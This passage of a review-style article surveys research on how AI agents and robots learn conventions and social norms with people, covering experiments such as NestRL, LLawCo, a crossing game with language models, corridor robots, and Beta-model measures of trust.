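The experiments support the idea behind the proof. Biswas and colleagues trained six agent designs in levels, and the agents' success rates were 5 to 28 percentage points lower with new partners than with their training partners. The drop was 81 points for agents that had learned together.

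An agent's level also determined whether it led or followed, although nobody had programmed either role. Level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after the level-0 cook in 85.5 per cent of episodes. But when two level-1 agents worked together, they succeeded only 63 per cent of the time. The level-2 agent had practised with partners that wait, so it learned to go first. It committed before its partner in about 80 per cent of episodes, and the partner then usually reached for an ingredient of the same salad.

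The level-2 agent succeeded 82 per cent of the time with adaptive partners it had never encountered. The other five designs, all from earlier research, also succeeded more often when trained in levels, and one improved from 35 to 92 per cent. The choice of practice partners therefore seems to matter more than the details of the network.

### When the partner cannot follow

Going first is less useful if the partner cannot make the chosen salad. In a second kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the agent had to find out which. It learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it. Partners that could use the ingredient reached for one of their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for partners that couldn't. The level-2 agent succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for agents trained with fixed partners. It still had trouble recovering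 from a wrong guess. When the first ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61 per cent of cases, and only 21 per cent of those episodes ended in success.

Biswas and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1, a language model from OpenAI, without training it in either kitchen. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time in the first kitchen, more often than NestRL, but only 33 per cent in the second. Its success rate there rose from 16 per cent in the first episode with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth, as it slowly learned what its partner could do.

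### NestRL with real people

All of these partners were programs. Biswas and colleagues also tested NestRL with 25 people recruited online. Each played two rounds of five 40-second episodes with NestRL and two rounds with PACE, an earlier method whose agent had trained with fixed partners. The pairs delivered their salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE. Participants felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for PACE.

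The success rate also rose over the five episodes with NestRL, while it stayed roughly flat with PACE. This suggests that the person and the agent were forming a habit. But both could learn from each episode, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Five episodes also last less than three and a half minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether habits last overnight or through a change of task.

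When all the salads are equally good, it does little harm if the machine usually leads, but in a care home the person may have good reasons for doing things differently. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a more cautious approach, published by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues in 2017. Their robot estimates how willing a person is to adapt. If the person is unwilling, the robot follows. Otherwise it steers the pair towards a faster way of working, so the approach still relies on the assumption that faster is better.

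### Turning failures into rules

NestRL stores what it learns in the weights of a neural network, where a partner cannot read it. Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, put the lessons of joint work into words instead. Their method trains language models that plan the actions of two simulated robots, which can also send each other messages. It works as follows:

1. The two agents attempt many household tasks, and the method separates the failures from the successes.
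2. The language model reads the record of each failure and writes down the main reason for it. In one case, an agent kept asking its partner to put objects on the table but never picked any up itself.
3. The model condenses these reasons into at most five rules, which the researchers call laws, such as "Plan Before Acting" and "Confirm Completion".
4. The model selects successful attempts that fit the laws. For every action in them, it rewrites the agent's reasoning so that it refers to the most relevant law.
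5. The researchers fine-tune the model on these examples, meaning that they train it further until it tends to produce similar reasoning and actions. They also include the laws in its instructions when it works on new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. PARTNR-Dialog, which they built by adding messages to an existing benchmark, has 2,000 household tasks for training and 1,000 for testing. The share of test tasks that the agents completed in full was:

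| Language model | Agents that cannot talk | Best earlier method with talking | LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62% | 52% | 57% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 64% | 70% | 74% |

On average, LLawCo beat a leading earlier method in which agents talk by 4.5 percentage points. On the other benchmark, TDW-MAT, in which agents gather food and household objects, it beat another earlier method by 6.8 points. But with the smallest model, agents that could not talk did better than LLawCo. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may need such rules less.

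Both partners were language-model agents, including one labelled "Human" in an illustrated example. They also ran on the same model with the same laws, so the results don't show how well an agent would work with a partner that had never seen those laws. Agents trained together tend to fail with such partners.

Many of the laws are also closer to practical tips than to norms. Two of Gemma's laws, standing close enough to an object before picking it up and doing steps in the right order, account for 78 per cent of the rewritten reasoning in its training data. A law against both agents handling the same object at once is closer to a norm, but it accounts for less than 10 per cent.

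It is also unclear whether learning the laws from failures works better than writing them by hand. With Qwen, agents completed 67 per cent of tasks without the laws, 73 per cent with laws the researchers wrote by hand, and 74 per cent with the full method. Having some sensible laws clearly helped, but repeated runs of the full method varied between 72 and 74 per cent, so its one-point advantage over handwritten laws may be due to chance.

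One advantage of written laws is that people can inspect and change them. In a test on TDW-MAT, agents chose to message their partner in 92 per cent of cases when their laws included "Begin with a Plan". When the researchers replaced that law with "Prioritize Immediate Action", the figure fell to 19 per cent. A nurse could correct a law this way, but she would first have to notice that it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that laws learned from successful tasks can still encode undesirable behaviour.

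### What does the person learn?

A person and a machine both have to learn a shared habit, but so far the machine has done most of the learning. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) studied how people learn a robot's conventions. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot works out what the person wants and helps. The robot interprets the joystick using a convention that beginners don't know.

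Suppose a notepad and a can of soup are side by side, and the robot initially considers both equally likely to be the target. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to a push straight ahead if the person wants the notepad, and 0.4 if the person wants the can. After such a push, its estimate of the probability that the person wants the notepad is only 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to an exaggerated push, well to the notepad's side, if the person wants the notepad, and 0.05 if the person wants the can. That push raises the estimate to 0.3 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a person who exaggerates gets help sooner.

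Jonnavittula and Losey's robot teaches this by moving the arm. It guesses the target, then chooses the movement that would have made it most certain of that guess if the person had made it with the joystick. A limit on how far the movement may depart from the best path keeps the robot useful while it teaches. The robot only helps when the limit is zero and only demonstrates when there is no limit.

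Twenty-seven people tried the method with a real robot arm. One group learned the convention from the robot's demonstrations, another had written instructions, and a third had to work it out by trial and error. People who saw demonstrations were the most likely to complete the task with fewer joystick inputs than average. Eight of the nine people in that group picked up the convention after one or two tries. The ninth kept pushing against the robot to cancel out its movements. Demonstrations also worked best for a deliberately odd convention, in which small left-right wiggles meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "fetch the soup can".

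Between these two tests, the researchers moved the objects to see whether people would carry over the first convention. They hardly did, as people's joystick movements in all three groups made their target only 2 to 4 per cent clearer to the robot than before the training.

But the robot didn't help in this part of the study; it only went where people steered it. Jonnavittula and Losey point out that people may have seen no need to exaggerate. A convention is worth following only while the other party responds to it. Someone alone in a corridor, for example, has no reason to keep right. The result therefore doesn't show that people had forgotten the convention or couldn't apply it elsewhere. A better test would move the objects and leave the robot's help on.

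### Learning in both directions

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured what people and robots learned about each other. In a browser game, 135 people each commanded three simulated robot scouts on a partly unknown map. The scouts had to reach the far corner and could also save time, explore, collect resources and investigate suspicious devices. Each player received weights for these four goals, but the scouts could not see these weights. The scouts proposed routes, and the player accepted or rejected each one.

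The scouts learned from these answers in two ways. They treated each answer as evidence of what the player valued. If a player rejected a detour to collect gold, resources probably mattered little to that player. The scouts also assumed that players were trying to teach them, so they tried to infer why a player had chosen one combination of answers over the other seven possible for three proposals.

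One group of players saw only the proposals. A second also got a one-sentence reason, for example, that the route would save time. A third got a fuller explanation that included the drawbacks and the scouts' current estimate of the player's priorities.

Yuan and colleagues measured how closely the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the true one, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The score was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Four goals form six pairs, so 0.5 means the scouts had roughly one or two pairs in the wrong order, and 0.2 means two or three. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the improvement must have come from better answers from the players.

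The players' understanding of the scouts depended even more on explanations. Players who saw only proposals were no better at estimating the scouts' priorities at the end of the game than at the beginning, so watching a partner act for a whole game was not enough to work out its goals. Both groups that received explanations improved, and the group with full explanations did best. Trust in the scouts did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

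The mutual learning was still limited. The researchers set the players' priorities, so players had no reason to reconsider them, as someone might when a partner points out a drawback. The scouts also started with the same general model of people for every player. Yuan and colleagues suggest that over several games, a machine could replace this with a model of the particular person.

Other studies support telling people what a robot has learned. In a review, Habibian and colleagues find that people teach better when they know where the robot is uncertain, since they can concentrate on those parts. One robot arm had inflatable pads at its joints, and a person guiding the arm by hand could feel a pad swell when the robot was uncertain how to move that joint. Habibian and colleagues also link such feedback to greater trust and to people and robots adapting to each other. But they conclude that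 it is still unclear if and when the two reach a mutual understanding, partly because researchers mostly rely on questionnaires given after the task.

Feedback also takes effort to interpret. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, a 2025 overview of one research group's work, reports that feedback is not worthwhile when it can barely improve performance or when people struggle to understand it. A robot that plays Sally a song before her pill probably doesn't need to explain itself every evening. It should explain itself when it changes the routine, because she cannot tell from one unusual evening whether it has learned something new or made a mistake.

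### When does a habit become a norm?

Sally's song is a habit between her and one robot. Yuan and colleagues mention a distinction from the study of conversation between personal common ground, which comes from events that two partners took part in together, and communal common ground, which members of a community can take for granted with each other. None of the experiments in this area followed a habit from personal to communal common ground, so we have to work out the steps from the definitions.

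A habit becomes a convention of the group when people expect it from partners they have never worked with. In the drawing games that Hawkins and colleagues review, this happened when each player worked with all the others in turn. A convention becomes a social norm when people also think that others ought to follow it. If a night nurse is surprised that the robot gives a new resident a pill without a song, she expects songs from robots in general. If she scolds the robot, she probably thinks that residents ought to get a song.

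Machines could change how habits spread. Among people, a habit passes from partner to partner, and anyone can decline to take it up. A developer, however, could take what one robot learned from Sally and copy it overnight to every robot in the building. All the residents would then get a song before their pills and might come to expect it, even if only Sally had wanted one. By contrast, an agent that starts afresh with every partner, as NestRL did in its experiments, cannot pass on any habit, even a good one.

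To avoid both problems, a robot would need to remember who it learned a habit with, and treat the habit as a guess when it meets someone else. With a new resident, it could play the song once and see how they react.

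## Do machines with explicit norms coordinate better with people?

A shared habit takes repeated meetings, but a driver and a pedestrian usually meet once, for a few seconds. They have to rely on norms that strangers share, and most of those norms are unwritten. In July 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported an attempt to express some of them as numbers and give them to a machine. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had people play a simple computer game, looked for what set the good rounds apart from the bad ones, and wrote the answer into instructions for language models. (The first author is Yi Yang, not the linguist Charles Yang.)

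### A game at a crossing

One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Their paths cross at a right angle and neither can steer, so they can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. A round lasts about six seconds.

Both players start with 50 points and lose 16.7 for every second they spend changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever gets through first earns another 50. After a collision, the vehicle's player gets −100 points and the pedestrian's player gets −150.

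Suppose the vehicle accelerates for one second and gets through first, while the pedestrian keeps a constant speed. The vehicle's player ends with 50 − 16.7 + 50 = 83.3 points and the pedestrian's with 50, for a total of 133.3. The total doesn't depend on who goes first, because one of them always gets the bonus. A pair that avoids a collision scores between 50 and 150, depending only on how much the two change speed. A pair that collides scores −250, which cancels out almost two rounds like this one.

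Ninety-six adults, in groups of three, played 3,456 rounds with one another. In each round, two of the three played each other and the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their opponent was. Sometimes the pedestrian had a better starting position or speed, sometimes the vehicle did, and sometimes neither did, in which case two players who both held their speed would reach the crossing at the same moment.

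### Three principles and how to measure them

Yang and colleagues sorted the rounds by total score. In the best rounds, one player accelerated while the other held a steady speed. In middling rounds, both accelerated before one gave way. In the worst rounds without a collision, both accelerated and then both braked before either got through. The researchers drew three principles from this comparison.

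**Outcome predictability** means that both players can soon tell how the round will end. To measure it, the researchers trained a neural network on the human rounds. It looks at the last second of play and estimates the probability *p* of each outcome: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities,

*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.14 + 0.29 + 0.11 = 0.54 bits. If all three outcomes are equally likely, it is 1.58 bits, the maximum. In the best rounds, entropy fell quickly, but before collisions it stayed high until late. The researchers added up entropy over each round and found that a total of 5.27 roughly separated the best rounds from the middling ones. If time is measured in seconds, entropy held at its maximum would reach that total after 3.3 seconds.

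**Value alignment** means that one player claims priority and the other yields. The measure comes from psychology, where social value orientation describes how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff relative to their own. It is an angle, with 0° for pure self-interest and 90° for pure altruism:

*θ* = arctan(*r*ₒ / *r*ₛ).

Here *r*ₛ and *r*ₒ estimate how well the round is going for the player and for the other party. Both grow with average speed so far, and *r*ₛ also grows if the player is currently going faster than people usually do. If both players have made equal progress, a vehicle going 1 metre per second faster than usual has an angle of about 20°, and a pedestrian going half a metre per second slower than usual has one of about 70°. Pedestrian speeds count double because the pedestrian's path is half as long. These angles add up to 90°, the sum the researchers found in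 the best rounds. If both players push ahead by these amounts, the sum is 40°, and if both hold back, it is 140°.

The angle measures speed, so it cannot distinguish a considerate pedestrian from a distracted one. Two players who both travel at the usual speed also get 45° each, for a perfect total of 90°, even if they are about to collide.

**Advantage awareness** means the players recognise who is better placed to go first. In the human rounds, whoever started closer or faster tended to go first. The vehicle also went first more often after an even start, and its player had less to lose in a collision. The researchers therefore advise that an agent accelerate if it has an advantage at the start and hold its speed if it doesn't. Later in the round, a vehicle may be more assertive and a pedestrian should be more cautious. This principle describes who gives way in the game, which may differ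 from who should give way on a street.

### Five language models and recorded people

Language models respond too slowly to play such a game live, so the researchers put them into recordings of the human rounds. At 6,924 moments, a model took over one player for two seconds and chose a new target speed every half second, while the other player followed the recorded path. The neural network then estimated how likely the model was to collide and to go first.

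The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. With only a description of the game, none of them matched people on both measures. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a higher collision risk than people without being more likely to go first. Doubao was more likely than people both to go first and to collide. GPT was safer than people but went first less often.

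Telling the models to predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own hardly changed their choices. Telling them to fear collisions made them safer but timid. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama became safer than people when given the three principles, and were as likely as people to go first. Doubao became more likely to go first without extra risk, and GPT remained timid, though less so than with the other instructions. DeepSeek's choices suggest one reason for the improvement. With the basic instructions, it held its speed 66.5 per cent of the time, which is dangerous if the other player does too. With the principles, that fell to 43.6 per cent.

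However, the comparison favored the principles, because only the models that received them also saw the running entropy and both players' angles. Some of the improvement may come from a forecast by a network trained on thousands of human rounds. The researchers also chose lightweight models to imitate the limited time people have to think, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models.

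### Live rounds with people

For live play, Yang and colleagues trained a small, fast network for each of the four sets of instructions to copy DeepSeek's choices under those instructions. Twenty-four new people played 72 rounds each, 18 with each network. They believed the researchers were pairing them as in the first experiment, but every opponent was an agent.

The table gives average points per round. Most figures are estimates, worked out from the percentages the researchers report and the scores of individual players.

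| Agent's instructions | Agent | Human partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Predict the opponent first | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Fear collisions | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| *Two people, for comparison* | 41 | 41 | 83 |

With the three principles, the total was nearly four times as high as with the basic instructions and 43 per cent higher than for two people. The fourfold difference is so large mainly because the basic agent did badly. The agent simply told to fear collisions is a tougher comparison, and the total with the principles was only 12 per cent higher than with that agent. That one instruction accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement over human pairs.

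People gained more from the principles than the agent did. They averaged 68 points with the agent and about 41 against each other, which suggests that it often let them go first.

The human pairs may also have been an easy standard to beat. Players' pay in the first experiment depended on their final ranking, so each had some reason to want the others to do badly. People who meet at a real crossing aren't ranked against each other, and they have much more to lose than 150 points.

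Yang and colleagues also used DeepSeek to test the principles separately and in pairs, without human participants. In the recordings, each principle on its own lowered the estimated collision risk, and all three together lowered it the most. Advantage awareness contributed least there, but it made a large difference when an agent played a copy of itself. Two identical agents may both be willing to take complementary roles but have no way to decide who takes which. Ana and Ben have the same problem when only one can get through the corridor at a time, and a head start can settle who goes first.

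### Can a machine get there by imitation?

The researchers then tested whether an agent could learn the same skill just by copying people. They trained one agent on all the human rounds and three others on progressively better selections of those rounds. These four and the four DeepSeek-based networks all played one another, with 1,000 rounds for every pairing and assignment of roles. None of the imitators matched the agent with the three principles. The imitator trained only on the best rounds did worse than the other three imitators.

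Yang and colleagues explain that an agent that has seen only successes never learns to recover from a bad start. In the best rounds, one player yields from the beginning, so the recordings don't show what to do when both accelerate. The agent also had fewer rounds to learn from. Evidence from a real robot fits their explanation. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes a wheeled robot whose imitation training also covered corrective behaviour. The robot avoided pedestrians in 76 per cent of real-world tests, compared with 18 and 29 per cent for two versions of an earlier system, though the systems may have differed in other ways.

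Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. Their results don't support such a general claim, because the agent that did best with people was also an imitator. It was trained by the same procedure as the other agents, but it copied DeepSeek's choices instead of people's. People in the recordings sometimes hesitated or crashed, and an agent that copies them will tend to do the same.

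Robot arms provide a clearer example of how much the demonstrator matters. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of people working alongside two arms controlled remotely by human operators rather than by a hidden rule-book. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators only paused when the other person reached in, and the robot trained on these recordings often hit people. After the researchers told operators to pull the arms back, the trained robot learned to move out of the way. The robot learned to yield by imitation, but only after the researchers had made sure that the operators yielded.

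Yang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, again without live human players. An agent rewarded mainly for its own score had an estimated collision risk of about 15 per cent. With extra rewards based on the principles, the risk fell to about 5 per cent, and the agent got the highest total of the ten agents in a larger tournament. But the researchers also doubled the penalty for a likely collision, added a reward for the two players' joint payoff, and included no separate term for advantage awareness. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the principles.

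### Who learned the norms?

In the Tsinghua study, the researchers did most of the learning. They compared the rounds, chose the measures and wrote the principles into the agents' prompts. The norms came from observed human behaviour, but nothing that happened in the live rounds changed how the agents played. If people in another city settled such encounters differently, someone would have to repeat the analysis.

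The study also provides little evidence about the effects of shared history. The researchers hid opponents' identities so that players could not return a favour or hold a grudge. This suits a study of strangers, but it rules out the kind of improvement that NestRL's user study found over five rounds with the same partner. People also didn't know they were playing machines. A pedestrian who recognises a driverless car and knows it will always brake may behave differently.

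The experiment also did not measure what players thought others *ought* to do, a normative expectation that Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires. The three principles could be norms, but they could also just be good tactics for a game that heavily penalizes collisions.

### Learning which questions people will answer

An earlier field study, *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022), has almost the opposite strengths. Its agent asked people on Instagram questions about photos they had posted, and used the answers to get better at recognising what was in pictures. Nobody had to reply, so the agent also had to learn which questions people were willing to answer.

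Its reward combined these two aims:

*R* = *α* × *R*(interaction) + (1 − *α*) × *R*(knowledge).

The interaction reward came from a classifier that estimated whether people would give a useful answer, based on how they had reacted to earlier questions. The knowledge reward was higher when the agent was less certain of the answer. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the agent is choosing among three questions, with these illustrative rewards:

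| Question | Interaction | Knowledge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the shirt? | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Is this tool for left-handed people? | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| What are the light posts made of? | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

An agent rewarded only for replies would ask about the shirt, and one rewarded only for knowledge would ask about the tool. The combined reward favours asking about the light posts.

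Over eight months and 236,000 interactions, the share of questions that got a useful answer rose from 22 to 33 per cent, fairly close to the 37 per cent reached when human editors improved the agent's questions. An agent with only the knowledge reward asked longer and harder questions, and its response rate fell to 12.3 per cent. An agent with only the interaction reward got the most replies but kept asking about colours and the time of day, which taught it little. On an image recognition test, the agent with both rewards answered 39.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 31.4 per cent for the agent with only the knowledge reward.

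This agent learned from its own experience with real people where it was deployed. Over time, it asked more about materials and colours, and less often asked people to count things or explain why someone was doing something. But it learned from a very large number of people, interacting with each only once, so it formed no history with anyone.

The agent also learned only part of what makes a question appropriate. Its classifier treated silence as a reason not to ask similar questions, which is the opposite of how the Classifier Norm Model treats it. But someone who doesn't reply may never have seen the question. The agent also had little chance to learn what would offend people, because paid workers checked every question before it appeared.

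### Trials with physical robots

Recent corridor experiments use physical robots to test outcome predictability, one of the Tsinghua principles. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth in a laboratory hallway two metres wide while a wheeled robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot. The researchers measured how long before the closest approach it became clear that the person and robot would pass at a comfortable distance, and asked people to rate the robot's competence from 1 to 9.

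| Robot's behaviour | Passing settled | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforces the side on which the two are starting to pass | 1.63 s before | 5.75 |
| Signals a side after predicting the person's choice | 1.16 s before | 5.66 |
| Signals a side chosen at random | 1.22 s before | 5.05 |
| Avoids collisions without signalling | 0.28 s before | 5.05 |
| Makes its destination clear | 0.08 s before | 4.62 |

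People had a convention, since 69 per cent of encounters ended with both parties passing on the same side. But following it was not enough for smooth passing. The two versions of the robot that did not signal a side followed the convention most often, in 76 and 81 per cent of encounters, because they left the choice to the person. People and robot settled how to pass much earlier when the robot chose a side at random, although it went against the convention about half the time. But people rated that robot no more competent than the one without signals, and some complained that it didn't adapt to them. Good coordination seems to need both a clear signal and some attention to what the person is doing.

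In a second experiment, 45 other people listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The two adaptive versions still settled the passing side earlier than the one without signals, but people no longer rated the versions differently. Most participants were young, and the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, so a faster robot or a crowded corridor could give different results.

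A hand-written convention can also work well if the robot makes its choice visible. Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, programmed a delivery robot for Toyota's Woven City in Japan to move to the left, the customary side there, when someone approached within eight metres. In a study with 42 people, this robot seemed safer, smoother and more polite in a straight hallway than versions that slowed, stopped or swerved at close range. At blind corners, no version was clearly better. In an earlier pilot with ten people, some felt anxious about a robot that kept to one side throughout, because they couldn't tell whether it might suddenly move, and they preferred to see it move over.

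None of these corridor robots learned a norm, and real buildings are less orderly than a test hallway. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. The robots could avoid collisions but had trouble with the mutual adjustments pedestrians make, and failed to recognise which people were together. A sudden stop could leave passers-by unsure whether to wait or go. Yang and colleagues note that breaking social norms can also erode trust.

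### Why data on physical interaction are scarce

Researchers cannot download data on physical interactions the way they can download text. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that records of movement, contact and recovery from mistakes don't exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Each recording needs equipment, operators, a suitable place, calibration and safety procedures, according to *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026).

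The experiments above are small. All 3,456 human rounds of the Tsinghua game add up to about six hours of play. In the first hallway experiment, 45 people produced roughly 1,350 encounters in sessions of up to 40 minutes each. At that rate, collecting as many encounters as the Instagram agent had would take nearly 8,000 people and more than 5,000 hours. Many studies are even smaller. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) tested a robot in a corridor with ten participants, all men and most in their early twenties.

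Existing recordings often leave out what matters for norms. Song and colleagues found that the large collections used to train robot arms usually show a robot working alone, so they contain no examples of yielding or handing something over. Near-collisions and other rare events are also missing, because developers mostly record successful demonstrations. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) calls for data on both parties' movements, the forces between them, what each intended, and how safe and comfortable the person felt, not all of which a camera alone can record.

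Long-term data are harder to collect than data from short trials. Robots break down, somebody has to visit to repair them, and researchers must protect the privacy of everyone nearby, as *Introducing M* (2026) describes. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people who care for older adults teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms over up to three visits, but the study doesn't test whether the robot learns the norms of the home.

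## When do learned norms give people good reason to trust a machine?

Suppose a night nurse leaves the robot to give Sally her pill at eight while she sees to someone on another floor. She predicts that the robot will do it. She also relies on the robot, because she has planned her evening around that prediction and Sally will suffer if it is wrong. She may also hold the robot to an obligation, meaning she thinks it ought to give Sally the pill and would feel let down, as well as surprised, if it didn't.

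People use the word "trust" for all of these, but one can be present without another. If a robot always stops in doorways, people can predict that it will, but they would not rely on it in a fire. They rely on lifts without thinking that a lift owes them anything. The nurse might also hold a colleague to a promise that she expects him to break.

Haring (2023) points out in *On Robot Acceptance and Trust* that roboticists share no definition of trust, which makes their experiments hard to compare. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) defines trust, in a sense close to reliance, as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It distinguishes between models that estimate trust using a robot's performance and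 models that use social and ethical norms.

Obligation is the hardest of these ideas to apply to a machine. A robot cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so people have to complain to the care home or the manufacturer. A norm still helps because it gives people a standard to hold either one to. For the robot itself, it is more useful to ask how far people have good reason to rely on it. Their trust is calibrated if it matches how trustworthy the robot is in the matter at hand.

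### From a shared norm to trust

The argument for trusting a machine that shares a person's norms is that the person can predict what it will do, notice when it does something else, and expect it to correct the mistake. Each of these claims is plausible but depends on something that learning a norm does not guarantee.

Prediction matters because people cannot see inside a robot. In the theoretical review *Trust as Extended Control*, Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) describe trust as a confident belief about how a machine will respond to one's own actions. A norm that everyone knows can give people this confidence without their having to study the machine. But the machine must have learned the right norm, and the person must know that it has. Most of the norms that Oldenburg and Tan's learner learned in the orchard were false, so anyone who assumed that it shared the group's norms would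 have mispredicted some of its actions. A robot may also act as people would in ordinary cases but differently in rare ones. For example, if a robot has kept right on a hundred trips through an empty corridor, nobody can tell from those trips whether it has learned to keep right always or to keep right unless a bed is coming.

A norm also lets people recognize some surprising behavior as a fault. If people in this hospital stand aside for beds, anyone who sees a robot blocking one knows that something is wrong. But staff may never find out if the robot discusses Sally's medication with a visitor while none of them are around. Even when people see that a robot is faulty, they don't always act on it. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (Zonca and Sciutti, 2021) cites several experiments in which people followed a robot's instructions too readily, even after it had behaved unreliably.

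Repairing trust depends partly on why the machine broke the norm. In the experiment in *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a virtual human or robot partner led participants along a route and warned them of danger. After participants ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the breach as an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness measured, while explaining it as a choice repaired the partner's perceived ability but not its perceived benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for virtual human and robot partners.

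People may forgive a robot less easily for choosing to break a norm than for malfunctioning. This is a problem for machines that reason about norms, because they constantly choose to break one norm to keep another. For example, a robot might interrupt Sally's song because the pill matters more. To explain itself honestly, it would have to say that it interrupted her on purpose.

Esterwood and Robert (2023) report in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* that research on apologies, denials and promises by robots has produced mixed results. An apology can raise trust without making the robot more reliable, so it gives people good reason to trust the robot again only if the robot then behaves differently.

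A learned norm gives people good reason to rely on a machine when they know which norm it has learned and have seen it follow that norm in similar cases, and when somebody would notice a breach and get it corrected. These conditions do not establish whether the norm deserves to be followed.

### Keeping score

The simplest mathematical models of trust count successes and failures, a record that Dey's "trust-aware memory" would also need to keep. In the Beta model, the estimate takes the form of a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. It usually starts at (1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the average of the curve is

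(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

With eight successes and two failures, the curve is at (9, 3) and its average is 9/12 = 0.75. The width of the curve shows how uncertain the estimate is, and a longer record makes it narrower:

| Record | Estimate | Standard deviation | Estimate after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
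| 80 successes, 20 failures | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

Researchers can use the same model to estimate how reliable a robot is and how much someone trusts it. Trust is miscalibrated when the two estimates differ. If the nurse's trust corresponds to 0.9 but the robot's record supports only 0.75, she trusts it too much.

The order of events affects how much people trust a robot, though it makes no difference in the basic Beta model. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that a robot's success raised trust more if it came early in a task. They also found that failures lowered trust more in a highly trusted robot than in a distrusted one.

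Dagdanov and colleagues make the model more flexible. A person first guides a robot arm through moving tiles, and the robot learns from these demonstrations what good performance looks like. It then scores each step of its own work instead of recording only a success or failure at the end. The method also fits the weights of successes and failures to the trust each person reports. For example, if failures counted double for the nurse, eight successes and two failures would give 9/14, or about 0.64.

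### What a single number hides

Suppose staff watch two robots for ten evenings each. They record whether each robot gave the right pill on time and whether it kept quiet about medication in front of visitors. The Beta estimates are in brackets.

| | Right pill on time | Kept quiet | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | 10 of 10 (0.92) | 5 of 10 (0.50) | 15 of 20 (0.73) |
| **Robot B** | 5 of 10 (0.50) | 10 of 10 (0.92) | 15 of 20 (0.73) |

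Robots A and B have the same combined score, but the nurse should treat them differently. She could use Robot A on evenings without visitors, while Robot B shouldn't handle pills at all.

Researchers often call these two kinds of trust "performance trust" and "moral trust." *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) traces the distinction to 2018 work by Ullman and Malle. A fair experimental comparison of the two requires failures of equal size, one from incompetence and one from a moral breach. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues planned such a comparison in a search-and-rescue task.

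Small experiments suggest that moral trust and performance trust can change separately. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) tested a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall on a Danish campus. Twenty-four people took part, but technical problems left only 14 for the analysis. After the robot deliberately violated their trust, moral trust fell sharply (*p* = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The sample was too small to show that performance trust stayed the same.

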